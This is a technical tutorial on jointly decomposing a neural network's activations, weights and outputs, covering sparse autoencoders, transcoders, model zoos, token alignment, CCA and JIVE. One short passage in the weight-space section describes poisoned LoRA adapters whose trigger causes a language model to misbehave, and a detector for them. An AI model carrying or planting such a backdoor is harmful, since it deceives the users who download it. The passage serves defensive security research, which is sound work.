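# Decomposing a neural network's activations, weights and outputs together

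## What the views of a network are and why one alone is not enough

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. Developers design the training procedure but do not choose the final weights, and in almost all cases they do not know how those weights produce the network's behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test the hypotheses.

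Most methods for the first step use a single set of measurements, usually the activity inside one layer. Joint decomposition looks for parts that account for several sets of measurements together, such as a network's internal activity and its outputs, or the activity of the same layer in two models. Each set of measurements is called a *view* of the network, and each part is called a *component*. A network with one hidden layer is enough to show why more than one view is useful.

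### Three views of a small network

The input to such a network is a list of numbers, x. The network multiplies x by a first weight matrix W₁ and applies a nonlinear function σ to each entry, which gives the hidden activations h = σ(W₁x). A second weight matrix turns these into the output, y = W₂h. A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A linear network has no σ. Running the network on a thousand inputs gives a table of activations and a table of outputs. Both have one row per input, and the activation table has one column per hidden neuron. The weights are the third view, and they are the same for every input.

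A network's outputs show what it does on the inputs someone has tried, but not how it does it. Behavioural tests can therefore confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

Activations show what information the hidden layer holds for each input, but not whether later parts of the network use it. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) imagine a model that treats the two numbers in each input as independent, although every pair in the data lies on a single complicated curve. The curve will appear in the activations, and an analyst may well find it and think it important, even though no computation in the model depends on it. Chughtai and Bushnaq distinguish such "features of the activations" from "features of the model".

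Weights contain the whole function, including its behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried. But they don't show which inputs occur in practice, and so which parts of the function matter. There are also far more weights than activations in a layer, which is one reason most work has started from activations.

### One function, many networks

Suppose a network has a single number at each stage and no nonlinearity, so that y = w₂·w₁·x. With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, the hidden activation is 2x and the output is 6x. With w₁ = 6 and w₂ = 1, the hidden activation is 6x and the output is again 6x. The two networks give the same output for every input, so they cannot be distinguished by their outputs alone, even though both weights differ and the second network's hidden activation is three times as large.

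With many hidden neurons, any invertible matrix A can take the place of the factor of three. If we replace W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹, the hidden activations change from h to Ah, but the outputs stay the same because W₂A⁻¹AW₁ = W₂W₁. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) makes the same observation about word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. If we transform the embeddings with a random matrix and undo the transformation in the next set of weights, the model is identical although its coordinates are completely different.

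Networks that solve a task equally well can have very different hidden activations. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived equations for the complete set of two-layer linear networks that solve a given task equally well. For one small task, which places items in a hierarchy, they picked a solution whose hidden activations trace the shape of an elephant. ReLU networks allow less freedom. Because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, a linear change to the hidden layer that preserves the network's outputs can only reorder the neurons or multiply each by a positive number. One can also duplicate a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. Even so, Braun and colleagues took a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons, trained on images of handwritten digits, and reshaped its activations on 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without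 changing the predicted class of any training image.

Training may favour some of these solutions over others. The same paper proves that the linear networks least sensitive to random noise in their weights have hidden activations that can differ only by rotations and reflections. In the one-number case, with inputs of typical size one, a little noise in both weights adds an error roughly proportional to w₁² + w₂², which is 13 for the weights (2, 3) and 37 for (6, 1). Hidden activations can therefore reflect the structure of the task if training favours robust solutions, but good outputs are not evidence that it did.

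### Components, scores and loadings

The analyst faces a choice of the same mathematical form even with a single network and fixed weights. The activations form a table X, with inputs as rows and neurons as columns. A linear decomposition approximates X as ZB, the product of two smaller tables. Each component has a column of Z containing its *scores*, which measure how strongly it is present in each input, and a row of B containing its *loadings*, which describe how it appears in each neuron. Reconstruction error is the mismatch between X and ZB, usually the average squared difference.

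We can decompose the outputs Y with the same scores, Y ≈ ZC. A component is *shared* between the views if it has substantial loadings in both B and C, and *individual* if it has them in only one.

Now suppose that the fit is perfect and X = ZB. For any invertible matrix R of the right size, X = ZRR⁻¹B = (ZR)(R⁻¹B). The new scores ZR and the new loadings R⁻¹B reproduce the data exactly as well as the old ones, and they may look nothing like them. Take two neurons and three pictures:

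| Picture | Activations | Scores on "cat" and "car" | Scores on "cat + car" and "cat − car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cat | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| a car | (0, 1) | 0, 1 | 1, −1 |
| both | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |

With "cat" and "car" as the components, the loadings are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and with their sum and difference, the loadings are (½, ½) and (½, −½). The reconstruction error is zero either way. Elhage and colleagues use this pair of concepts to describe what people want from a decomposition, since cat and car seem to be features, whereas their sum and difference seem to be mixtures of features. A decomposition is *identifiable* when the data and the stated assumptions leave only one answer, apart from trivial changes such as the order and scale of the components. Fit alone never makes a decomposition identifiable, so every method has to add an assumption. Principal component analysis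 (PCA), the standard method for summarising a table in a few directions, assumes that the directions are perpendicular and ranks them by how much variation they explain, but a network need not be organised that way.

### Superposition and the sparse methods

Most recent work assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few components are active on any one input. In the table above, the scores on "cat" and "car" have four nonzero entries, while those on the mixtures have five. The gap widens if pictures with both a cat and a car are rare. Assuming sparsity therefore favours "cat" and "car", the pair that people would choose.

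It also allows a layer to hold more features than it has neurons, which is called *superposition*. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, where each feature is absent from four inputs in five, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other. The interference is measured by *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when they coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In a regular pentagon, each direction has a cosine of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. An active feature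 therefore makes its neighbours look faintly active too, which does little harm as long as features are seldom active together. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the regime as having far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. It predicts neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and researchers do find them everywhere, but Barez and colleagues cite work in which such neurons arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature.

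If superposition is real, PCA cannot undo it, because PCA never returns more directions than the layer has dimensions. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) can. It is a small separate network that takes an activation vector h, computes a long list of scores z = σ(W_in·h + b), and rebuilds the vector as ĥ = Dz. Each column of D is one direction in a large learned dictionary, so the rebuilt vector is a weighted sum of a few dictionary directions. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the scores, where λ sets the balance between them. The columns of D usually have length one, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking its scores and lengthening the columns to match. The method assumes that the network stores at least some of its features as directions, which may overlap, as the Stanford blog post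 *Methodological disaster zone* spells out. An SAE can miss a considerable amount. Sharkey and colleagues report a 2024 test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million dictionary directions. The language-modelling loss rose to that of a model with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

A *transcoder* has almost the same form as an SAE, but it takes a layer's input and predicts the layer's output through a few active features. Researchers mostly apply it to the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a language model that runs a one-hidden-layer network at each position in the text. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky and colleagues, 2024) argues for transcoders using the example of an SAE feature after the MLP that appears to depend on a feature for Polish surnames before it. An experiment on one input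 can establish the dependence for that input, but not whether a feature for English surnames would have the same effect, or whether on other inputs the Polish feature is active and the later one is not. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) explains that, with transcoders, one feature's contribution to a later one is the earlier feature's activation on the given input multiplied by a fixed number that does not depend on the input. Transcoders are large, and those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features for each layer. A transcoder uses two views, a layer's input and its output, and the crosscoder extends the idea to the activations of several layers or models at once.

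Researchers check separately whether a component has a clear meaning and whether it has any effect, because a small reconstruction error does not establish either. In an *intruder test*, a judge sees several inputs that activate a component and one that does not, and tries to pick out the odd one. Success suggests that the activating inputs have something recognisable in common. *Ablation* means removing or shrinking a component and measuring what changes in the network. A large change is evidence that the network needs the component, but a small change is harder to interpret because another component may carry the same information.

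The sparsest description of a layer's activations is not always the one the model uses. Chughtai and Bushnaq describe a layer that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, in a model whose later layers use colour and shape independently. An SAE with four dictionary entries will learn one entry for each combination, because then only one is active at a time, whereas separate entries for colour and shape would need two. Changing the sparsity penalty is unlikely to help, and the activations alone contain nothing that favours the description the model uses. SAEs trained from different random seeds can also learn substantially different dictionaries.

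### What a second view can settle

Joint decomposition adds another view in the hope of removing some of this freedom. In the one-number networks, one has a hidden activation of 2x and an outgoing weight of 3, while the other has 6x and 1. The product of activation and outgoing weight is 6x in both. A component defined using both views together is therefore the same in both networks, unlike a component defined using either view alone.

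Chughtai and Bushnaq describe a case where the weights identify a direction that is hard to find from the activations alone. A layer of ten ReLU neurons takes in a single number x and learns to output x². Its output weights read only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of activations. The nine remaining perpendicular directions are by-products of the calculation, and an SAE or PCA fitted to the activations will most likely return a set of directions that omits the one that matters. They concede that inspecting the output weights is enough to find it here. In their harder version, 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions at once, each spread over ten neurons, so the ten-dimensional spaces overlap and simple inspection no longer works. These are thought experiments, and Chughtai and Bushnaq doubt that the standard version of any public technique, including those that use several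 layers, can handle all of them. They suggest using more layers or the weights, perhaps even splitting the weights directly into parts.

The outputs can also help resolve the ambiguity in the cat and car example. Suppose the network's only output indicates whether a cat is present. "Cat" then has a loading in the output table and "car" has none, while "cat + car" and "cat − car" both have one. An analyst can therefore reject the mixtures by requiring one component to be shared and the other to be individual to the activations. The scores of the shared component must then be those of "cat", up to scale. The individual component could still be "car" plus any amount of "cat", so a further assumption is needed to fix that amount. If both components affected the output, the same matrix R could mix them in both tables, and adding the outputs would not resolve the ambiguity.

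Finding a component in two views does not prove that the network uses it. Suppose we add a hidden neuron to a ReLU network, with the same incoming weights as a neuron that matters but outgoing weights of zero. Its activations match those of the useful neuron on every input, so it will load on whatever component the useful neuron shares with the outputs. Braun and colleagues note that adding neurons with arbitrary incoming weights and no outgoing weights preserves a network's function exactly. Ablating the added neuron therefore leaves the outputs unchanged, which shows that the network does not use it. No comparison of the activation and output tables could show this.

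A component may also exist in only one view. If the data never vary along some direction of the input space, the first layer can have any weights along that direction without affecting the activations or the outputs. Braun and colleagues added such weights to their digit classifiers, and the test error did not change until they added noise to the input images, when the added weights began to degrade the outputs.

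## Putting activations, weights and outputs into comparable tables

The joint decomposition X ≈ ZB, Y ≈ ZC uses one table of scores, Z, for both views. Row 17 of X and row 17 of Y must therefore describe the same thing, and the analyst has to choose what a row represents. For activations and outputs, the natural choice is the input. In an image classifier, each row is a picture. In a language model, each row is usually one position in a text, because the model computes an activation vector and a prediction for every *token*, the word or word fragment it processes as a unit. Activation tables from different layers of one model share these rows too. The columns need not match, so a table with 768 neurons can be paired with a table with 50,000 possible next tokens.

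Weights are the same for every input, so they have no scores to share and do not fit this scheme. Analysts either compute something from the weights that varies by input or collect many networks and give each one a row.

### Giving the weights a row per input

One option is to record how much each part of the weights contributes on each input. A *weight component* is a simple matrix uvᵀ that reads one direction v and writes one direction u. On input x, it adds (v·x)u to the layer's output, so v·x can serve as its entry in the row for x. The table's columns depend on how the analyst first splits the weight matrix into components. A large entry also does not prove that the component is necessary. If two components contribute 5u and −5u, both have large entries, but removing both would leave the output unchanged. Some weight-splitting methods therefore learn a *causal importance*, a value from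 0 to 1 that estimates how necessary a component is on a given input.

Another option is the gradient of an output with respect to the weights, which has one entry per weight and differs from input to input. Each entry measures how much the output would change if that weight changed slightly. For the network y = w₂·w₁·x, where x and both weights are single numbers, the gradient is (w₂x, w₁x). The gradient doesn't measure how much the network uses a weight, because a weight of zero contributes nothing to the output but can still have a large gradient.

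Gradient tables keep some of the arbitrariness of the weights. The networks with weights (2, 3) and (6, 1) both compute 6x, but their gradients are (3x, 2x) and (x, 6x). The tables are also very large. With 100 million weights and four bytes per number, one input takes 400 megabytes and ten thousand inputs take four terabytes. Analysts therefore have to compress the tables or work with summaries such as per-example Fisher matrices, which are built from products of these gradients. Gradients also describe only the effects of very small weight changes. If a ReLU neuron is off for an input, the gradient for its weights is zero, even if a moderate change to those weights would turn it on.

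### Populations of networks as data

If each row is a network, the analyst can use the weights directly, flattening each network's weights into one long row and putting other facts about the same network into a second table. *The Reference Matters* (2026) formalizes this as a collection of pairs (θ, a), where θ is the weights of a trained network and a is an attribute to predict from them. Researchers call this *weight-space learning*. A *model zoo* is a systematically generated population of networks with recorded training settings and performance.

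Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues built an early zoo of about 120,000 small image classifiers for *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020). All the classifiers had the same architecture, with 4,970 weights. The team trained about 30,000 of them on each of four image datasets, randomly choosing settings such as the learning rate and the type of initialisation. For each dataset, they fitted predictors of test accuracy on 15,000 networks and tested them on the rest. The results below are for greyscale CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average accuracy.

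| What the predictor receives | Columns | R², linear predictor | R², boosted decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 4,970 | 0.662 | 0.970 |
| Mean, variance and percentiles of all weights together | 7 | 0.186 | 0.914 |
| The same statistics for each layer, weights and biases apart | 56 | 0.727 | 0.984 |

The high best score probably comes partly from distinguishing failed networks from working ones, since the most common accuracy in this population was about 10%, the same as random guessing. The gap between the two predictors matters for joint decomposition because most standard methods are linear and would have missed much of this relationship.

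Later work has predicted many other attributes. Schürholt's *Hyper-Representations* (2024) recovers the state of training, the training settings and performance. *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2025) predicts properties of the loss landscape (how the error changes as the weights change), and *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) predicts which model descends from which. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) attempts to predict the final accuracy of a network that is still training.

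Security is another use. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) studies adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people download to customise a language model. Attackers have poisoned some of them so that a trigger causes bad behaviour. The paper's detector separated poisoned from benign adapters perfectly on held-out benchmarks for three model families, but the paper leaves attackers who adapt to the detector, and stronger shifts in the data, to future work. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) warns more generally that performance predictions can be unreliable for architectures and data outside the evaluation.

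Most of these studies predict an attribute from the weights rather than decompose two views jointly, but the design allows both. The second table can hold each network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, known as *probes*. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) cites several studies that combine weights with probe responses. *WeightCLIP* (2026) uses information about each network's training dataset to shape the representation of its weights. In all such designs, the components describe how networks differ, so no component will represent a mechanism that every network has in the same weights.

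### Reordered neurons

A population table assumes that each column means the same thing in every row, but columns of raw weights usually don't. Reordering a network's hidden neurons changes its row in the table without changing the network's function.

Suppose a network has one input, two ReLU neurons and one output, with incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weights (1, −1). The neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and their difference is x, so the network returns its input. Its row in the table is (1, −1, 1, −1). Swapping the neurons changes the row to (−1, 1, −1, 1), but the network still returns its input. PCA on these two rows finds a single component that accounts for all the variation in the weights, even though the two networks compute the same function. The average of the two rows is all zeros, and a network with those weights returns zero for every input.

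The number of equivalent rows grows very fast with the number of filters. The networks of Unterthiner and colleagues have three hidden layers of 16 filters each. The filters in one layer can be ordered in 16! ≈ 2 × 10¹³ ways, so the three layers together give about 10⁴⁰ rows for the same function.

*A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang et al., 2026) describes several ways to handle differences in neuron order. An analyst can align the networks by reordering each one's neurons to match a reference network as closely as possible, although finding the best match can take a great deal of computation. Alternatively, the analyst can train the predictor on reordered copies of each network, so that it learns to ignore the order. Researchers have also designed encoders whose output cannot depend on the order, for example by treating a network as a graph with neurons as nodes and weights as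 edges. Probing avoids the problem, because reordering a network's neurons does not change its responses to fixed inputs.

For a linear decomposition, the simplest choices are alignment, probe responses, and statistics that ignore order. The 56 statistics in the table above ignore order, which may be why they did better than all 4,970 weights. Alignment keeps the individual weights, so the analyst can trace a component back to them, but it works only to the extent that the networks have corresponding neurons. It also leaves other symmetries in place, such as the freedom to rescale each ReLU neuron. Han and colleagues consider many of the symmetries in transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to be only partly understood.

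### Few networks and many weights

Unterthiner and colleagues had three training networks for every weight, but with large models the weights far outnumber the networks. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) decomposes the weights of 500 vision transformers, 177 GPT-2 and Flan-T5 language models, and 50 versions of LLaMA3-8B. LLaMA3-8B has about eight billion weights, so the ratio there is 160 million weights to one network, although the paper works layer by layer.

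Suppose we have 300 networks with a million weights each and want to predict their accuracy from their weights. Unless one network's weights are a linear combination of the others', some linear formula fits all 300 accuracies exactly. A formula could fit random numbers just as well, so a perfect fit is no evidence that weights and accuracy are related. Similarly, when two tables have far more columns than rows, canonical correlation analysis finds false correlations between them, and the tables appear to share components that exist only in the sample.

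Summaries of variation also need care because 50 networks span at most 49 directions once we subtract their average, so 49 components always account for all the variation. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* reports the stronger result that the first few components capture most of it. The paper also reconstructs the weights of models outside the original set from a 16-dimensional subspace, which is a more informative test because new models do not have to lie in the span of the old ones.

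*Generative Modeling of Weights* (Zeng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case of overfitting to a population of networks. It examines four methods that learn from trained networks to generate weights for new ones. These mostly produced copies of their training networks or simple interpolations between them. They were no better than adding noise to existing weights at producing networks that were both different and good.

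Holding out networks guards against this only if they differ substantially from the networks the predictor was trained on. For this reason, Unterthiner and colleagues used one random seed per combination of training settings. They point to an earlier study that used three seeds per combination but did not keep all three on the same side of the split. In that study's data, the variance of the gap between training and test accuracy was about 10⁻⁵ among networks that differed only in seed, compared with 10⁻³ over all networks. A predictor could score well on that test by recognising a near-copy of a network it had already seen. The same caution applies to checkpoints from one training run and to models fine-tuned from one parent.

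### Matching tokens between models

When the rows are positions in a text, position 40 in one language model may not correspond to position 40 in another, because each model has its own *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into tokens. For example, "1989" is one token in one model and "198" followed by "9" in another (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*).

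Their procedure goes through both token sequences together. If the next token in each sequence has the same text, the two tokens form a row. Otherwise, it adds tokens to whichever side has the shorter text until the two sides match. It then keeps the activation at the last token of each side, here "1989" and "9". They hope the activation at "9" represents the whole number, since a language model's activations at a token can draw on the tokens before it. On 1,000 texts, the procedure aligned 99.2% for one pair of models and 99.1% for another. Most failures involved chat transcripts, and curly quotation marks and emoji were frequent causes.

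*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extends the procedure to four models at once. It ignores differences in capitalisation and spacing, and stops trying to align a stretch of text if a match would take more than 16 tokens from any model. Of 11,505 stretches of English web text, all but nine aligned completely, and 93% of the rows needed only one token from each model. Seven of the nine failures came from Khmer, Hebrew or Lao script and two from 17-digit strings in document identifiers. The losses are small for English text, but an analyst studying how a model handles Khmer or long numbers could lose many of the relevant rows.

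### Centring and scaling

*Centring* means subtracting each column's mean so that the decomposition describes variation around it. If a neuron's activation has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, the mean accounts for 100 of the 101 units in its average squared value, and the first component of an uncentred fit will describe that mean. For logits, the raw scores that a language model gives to each possible next token, the analyst should first subtract each row's mean. Adding the same constant to every logit in a row leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so without this step a component may describe a shift that has no effect on the predictions.

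After centring, the views still differ in size. Suppose we have 10,000 positions from a model with 768 activations and 50,277 logits per position, and the entries of both tables have a typical (root-mean-square) size of 1. The logit table has a larger sum of squared entries because it has more columns. A table's *Frobenius norm* is the square root of this sum, so dividing each table by its norm makes the two sums equal.

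| | Activations | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| Columns | 768 | 50,277 |
| Sum of squares before scaling | 7.68 million | 502.77 million |
| Share of the combined total | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| Frobenius norm | 2,771 | 22,423 |
| Sum of squares after scaling | 1 | 1 |
| Share of the combined total | 50% | 50% |

Scaling can change which component a method selects. Suppose component A explains half of the variation in the activations and none in the logits, while component B explains 1% of the variation in the logits and none in the activations. Before scaling, A reduces the combined squared error by 3.84 million and B by 5.03 million, so a method that minimises this error selects B. After scaling, the reductions are 0.5 for A and 0.01 for B, so the method selects A.

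Scaling the views to equal totals is still a choice, and it gives a view that is mostly noise as much influence as an informative one. The number of columns is also a poor guide to how much information a view contains. A language model usually computes its logits by multiplying a final activation vector by a fixed matrix, so if that vector has 768 entries, at most 768 of the 50,277 logit columns are linearly independent.

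Scaling the inputs may also fail to balance a method that selects which components are active. Ognev and colleagues used four models whose typical activation sizes differ by up to three orders of magnitude. Their method adds up the models' scores to choose the active components at each position, and with raw scores Gemma supplied 93% of the total. Rescaling the inputs to a common size reduced Gemma's share to 7% but raised Llama's to 40%. Only dividing each model's vector of scores by its norm gave every model a quarter. Reconstruction hardly changed, going from 92% to 93% of what separate SAEs achieve, so someone checking only the reconstruction error could have missed the imbalance.

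### Splitting held-out data by document

Tokens from one document resemble one another, since they share a topic, names and often whole phrases. If an analyst holds out 10% of positions at random, a 500-token document will almost certainly be split between the training and held-out sets. A component that has only learned the vocabulary of one article will then appear to work on held-out data. Each document should go entirely into one set, for the same reason that networks with the same training settings should, and near-duplicate documents should stay together. The averages and norms used for centring and scaling should come from the training documents alone.

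Ognev and colleagues held out an entire shard, one of the files that make up their corpus, and also found essentially the same agreement between models on Wikipedia text. Even so, one of six components they chose for having a clear meaning in all four models drew its strongest activations from only a few documents. Counting the documents that produce a component's strongest activations is an easy check on what it has learned.

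### Designs and the questions they can answer

| Views | What each row is | Question the design can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Activations and outputs of one network | An input, or a position in a text | Which patterns in the activations vary together with the outputs? |
| Activations of several layers | A position in a text | Which components appear in more than one layer? |
| Activations of several models | A matched stretch of text | Which components do the models have in common, and which belong to one? |
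| Use of each weight component, with activations or outputs | An input, or a position in a text | Which parts of the weights are active on which inputs? |
| Per-input gradients and outputs | An input, or a position in a text | Which small changes to the weights would alter the output, and on which inputs? |
| Weights and attributes of many networks | A network | Which differences in weights go with differences in accuracy, training or behaviour? |

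## Finding shared linear components

Once two views have matching rows, the simplest approach is to assume that every component contributes linearly to each view, as in X ≈ ZB and Y ≈ ZC. Researchers have applied three such methods to neural networks. Each optimises a different objective, so they suit different questions.

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Which patterns in two views correlate most strongly, however little variation they account for? | Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) |
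| How much variation do the views share, and how much belongs to only one of them? | Joint and individual variation explained (JIVE) |
| Which nonnegative parts add up to all the views? | Coupled matrix factorisation |

### Canonical correlation analysis

CCA, which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936, finds weight vectors a and b that maximise the correlation between Xa, a weighted sum of X's columns, and Yb, a weighted sum of Y's columns. It then finds further pairs of sums in the same way, each uncorrelated with all earlier pairs, until it has as many pairs as the narrower table has columns.

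In practice, the analyst computes all the pairs at once, starting with a singular value decomposition (SVD) of each centred table. The SVD writes X as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular score vectors of length one, the columns of V are loadings, and the *singular values* in Σ measure the size of each component. If U₁ comes from X and U₂ from Y, the singular values of U₁ᵀU₂ are the canonical correlations. As Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2017) explain in *Angle-based joint and individual variation explained*, each correlation is the cosine of a *principal angle* between the two sets of scores. An angle of 0° means the two views contain exactly the same pattern of scores, and 90° means the patterns are uncorrelated.

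The calculation does not use Σ, so CCA ignores how much variation a component accounts for. This is useful for comparing neural networks, because two linear networks with hidden activations h and Ah can compute the same function. CCA gives every pair of their components a correlation of 1, since an invertible change of columns does not affect it. But CCA can also rank first a direction with only a millionth of the variance in both views. *Partial least squares* (PLS) instead maximises the covariance of Xa and Yb, with a and b of length one. Covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, so PLS favours large components. Feng and colleagues show that it can wrongly identify a large individual component as shared.

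For each pair, CCA returns a correlation, two weight vectors and a score for every row in each view. Unlike loadings, the weights don't show how a component appears in each neuron. If two neurons have almost identical activations, CCA may give one a weight of 50 and the other −49, even though both have the same relationship to the component. Regressing a neuron's activations on the component's scores shows that relationship. CCA is suitable when both views have far more rows than columns and the analyst only wants to know what they have in common.

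### Perfect correlations between unrelated tables

Suppose X and Y each contain 768 columns of unrelated random numbers, with 1,000 rows. Each column is a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, and centring confines it to a 999-dimensional subspace. The weighted sums of X's columns fill a 768-dimensional subspace, and those of Y's columns fill another. These two subspaces must overlap in at least 768 + 768 − 999 = 537 dimensions, just as two different planes through the same point in a room must share a line. Every vector in the overlap is both a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns, so CCA must return at least 537 perfect correlations.

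Adding rows removes the perfect correlations before it removes the false ones. For large tables of independent, normally distributed numbers, the largest canonical correlation is close to 2√(c(1 − c)), where c is the number of columns in each table divided by one less than the number of rows. The formula holds for c up to one half.

| Rows | Largest correlation between two unrelated 768-column tables |
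|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 (at least 537 times) |
| 2,000 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 0.53 |
| 100,000 | 0.17 |

Text data may need even more rows than this, because positions in the same document are not independent.

One remedy is to reduce each table with PCA before applying CCA. With 50 components per table and 1,000 rows, the largest false correlation falls from 1 to about 0.44. However, PCA may discard a shared component because it has little variance. Another remedy is to regularise CCA. A ridge penalty adds a constant to the variance of every direction, which stops CCA from favouring directions that hardly vary. As the penalty grows, the results approach those of PLS. Other penalties push most of the weights to zero.

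A correlation that remains after either remedy may still be false, which a permutation test can check. The analyst repeatedly shuffles the rows of Y, reruns the whole analysis and records the largest correlation each time. A real correlation should exceed nearly all of the shuffled ones. In the 768-column example, the shuffled tables also give correlations of 1, so the test correctly finds no evidence of a relationship. With text, it is better to shuffle whole blocks of consecutive positions, because shuffling single positions destroys the resemblance between neighbours and makes the false correlations look smaller than they are. The analyst can also fit the weights on some documents and compute the correlation on others, where unrelated tables should give a value near zero.

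Two views can be related even when the estimated weights are unreliable. In *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares with application to brain-behavior associations*, Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024) simulated pairs of tables with a known relationship. At sample sizes typical of published studies, both methods gave unstable weights and inaccurate estimates of the relationship's strength. The same problems appeared in real data on brain images and behaviour, where about 1,000 people were too few for stable results but 20,000 were enough. An analyst who plans to interpret the weights therefore needs more data than one who only wants to show that two views are related.

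### Similarity scores and inspectable components

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) introduced SVCCA, the best-known early use of CCA on neural networks. It reduces each layer's activations with an SVD, applies CCA and averages the correlations to give a similarity score rather than a decomposition. Researchers used the score to compare layers, architectures and stages of training.

The average canonical correlation doesn't show which components two views share. Suppose one pair of layers has canonical correlations of 1 and 0, and another has 0.5 and 0.5. Both average 0.5, but only the first pair shares a component exactly. An analyst also can't examine or ablate a component using the average alone. CCA computes scores for each component, which an analyst can use to list the inputs on which it is strongest. When several correlations are equal, however, CCA determines only the space that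 their components span, and any rotation within that space is equally good.

Lewis, Gregor and Santos-Villalobos (2026) use the components themselves in *Representation Selection via Cross-Model Agreement using Canonical Correlation Analysis*. They applied CCA to pairs of models drawn from four vision transformers of different sizes, using a tenth of the training images from ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each pair, they projected the larger model's representation onto the directions that correlate with the smaller model's, which leaves as many columns as the smaller model has. They then trained a linear classifier on the result, and the table gives its accuracy on ImageNet's validation images.

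| Larger model and partner | Columns before and after | Original | PCA | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, with Tiny | 384 → 192 | 63.3% | 61.9% | 65.9% |
| Base, with Tiny | 768 → 192 | 68.6% | 65.8% | 69.9% |
| Base, with Small | 768 → 384 | 68.6% | 68.4% | 73.1% |
| Large, with Tiny | 1,024 → 192 | 79.6% | 78.1% | 76.3% |
| Large, with Small | 1,024 → 384 | 79.6% | 79.4% | 79.3% |
| Large, with Base | 1,024 → 768 | 79.6% | 79.8% | 80.9% |

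In these results, removing exactly 75% of the dimensions raised accuracy by 1.3 points, but removing 81%, the only larger cut, lowered it by 3.3 points. According to the abstract, however, removing more than 75% improves performance.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from agreement between models. Before projecting, CCA *whitens* each representation, making its directions uncorrelated and equal in variance. This alone can help a classifier that trains for a fixed number of steps. Lewis and colleagues also applied CCA to the smaller model in each pair, where the smaller model keeps all its columns. The Tiny model's accuracy rose from 34.2% to 44.7% with Small as its partner, and to 44.8% with either Base or Large. They interpret this as structure passing from the larger model to the smaller one. But when no columns are lost, the partner only determines how CCA rotates the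 whitened representation, and a rotation should make almost no difference to a linear classifier. Whitening is the more likely explanation, and would also explain why all three partners gave nearly the same result. The paper has no experiment with whitening alone, so the table's comparison with PCA has the same problem.

On Caltech-101, a smaller image collection, CCA reduced one model's accuracy from 86.3% to 55.2% and another's from 89.3% to 58.5%, while PCA improved both. Lewis and colleagues attribute the drop with CCA to the collection's very unequal class sizes, because common classes dominate the estimated covariances. Accuracy fell steadily as they increased the imbalance in the training data. An analyst who builds a table from mostly one kind of input may therefore get components that work poorly on other kinds.

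### Joint and individual variation

CCA does not describe the variation that belongs to only one view. JIVE does. It splits each table into a joint part, an individual part and noise:

X = J₁ + I₁ + E₁
Y = J₂ + I₂ + E₂

The joint parts J₁ and J₂ share the same scores. The individual parts I₁ and I₂ have their own scores, which must be uncorrelated with the joint ones. JIVE fits these parts by minimising the total squared noise. *Urban mapping in Dar es Salaam using AJIVE* (2024) recommends this kind of model when the analyst expects some structure common to all the tables and some unique to each.

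The original algorithm places the tables side by side, subtracts the current individual parts, and fits the joint part with an SVD. It then subtracts the joint part from the original tables and fits each individual part with a separate SVD. It repeats these two steps until the error stops falling. The analyst must choose the number of joint and individual components, usually with a permutation test. *Group integrative dynamic factor models with application to multiple subject brain connectivity* (2023) warns that the test can give the wrong number of joint components when the individual components of different tables are correlated.

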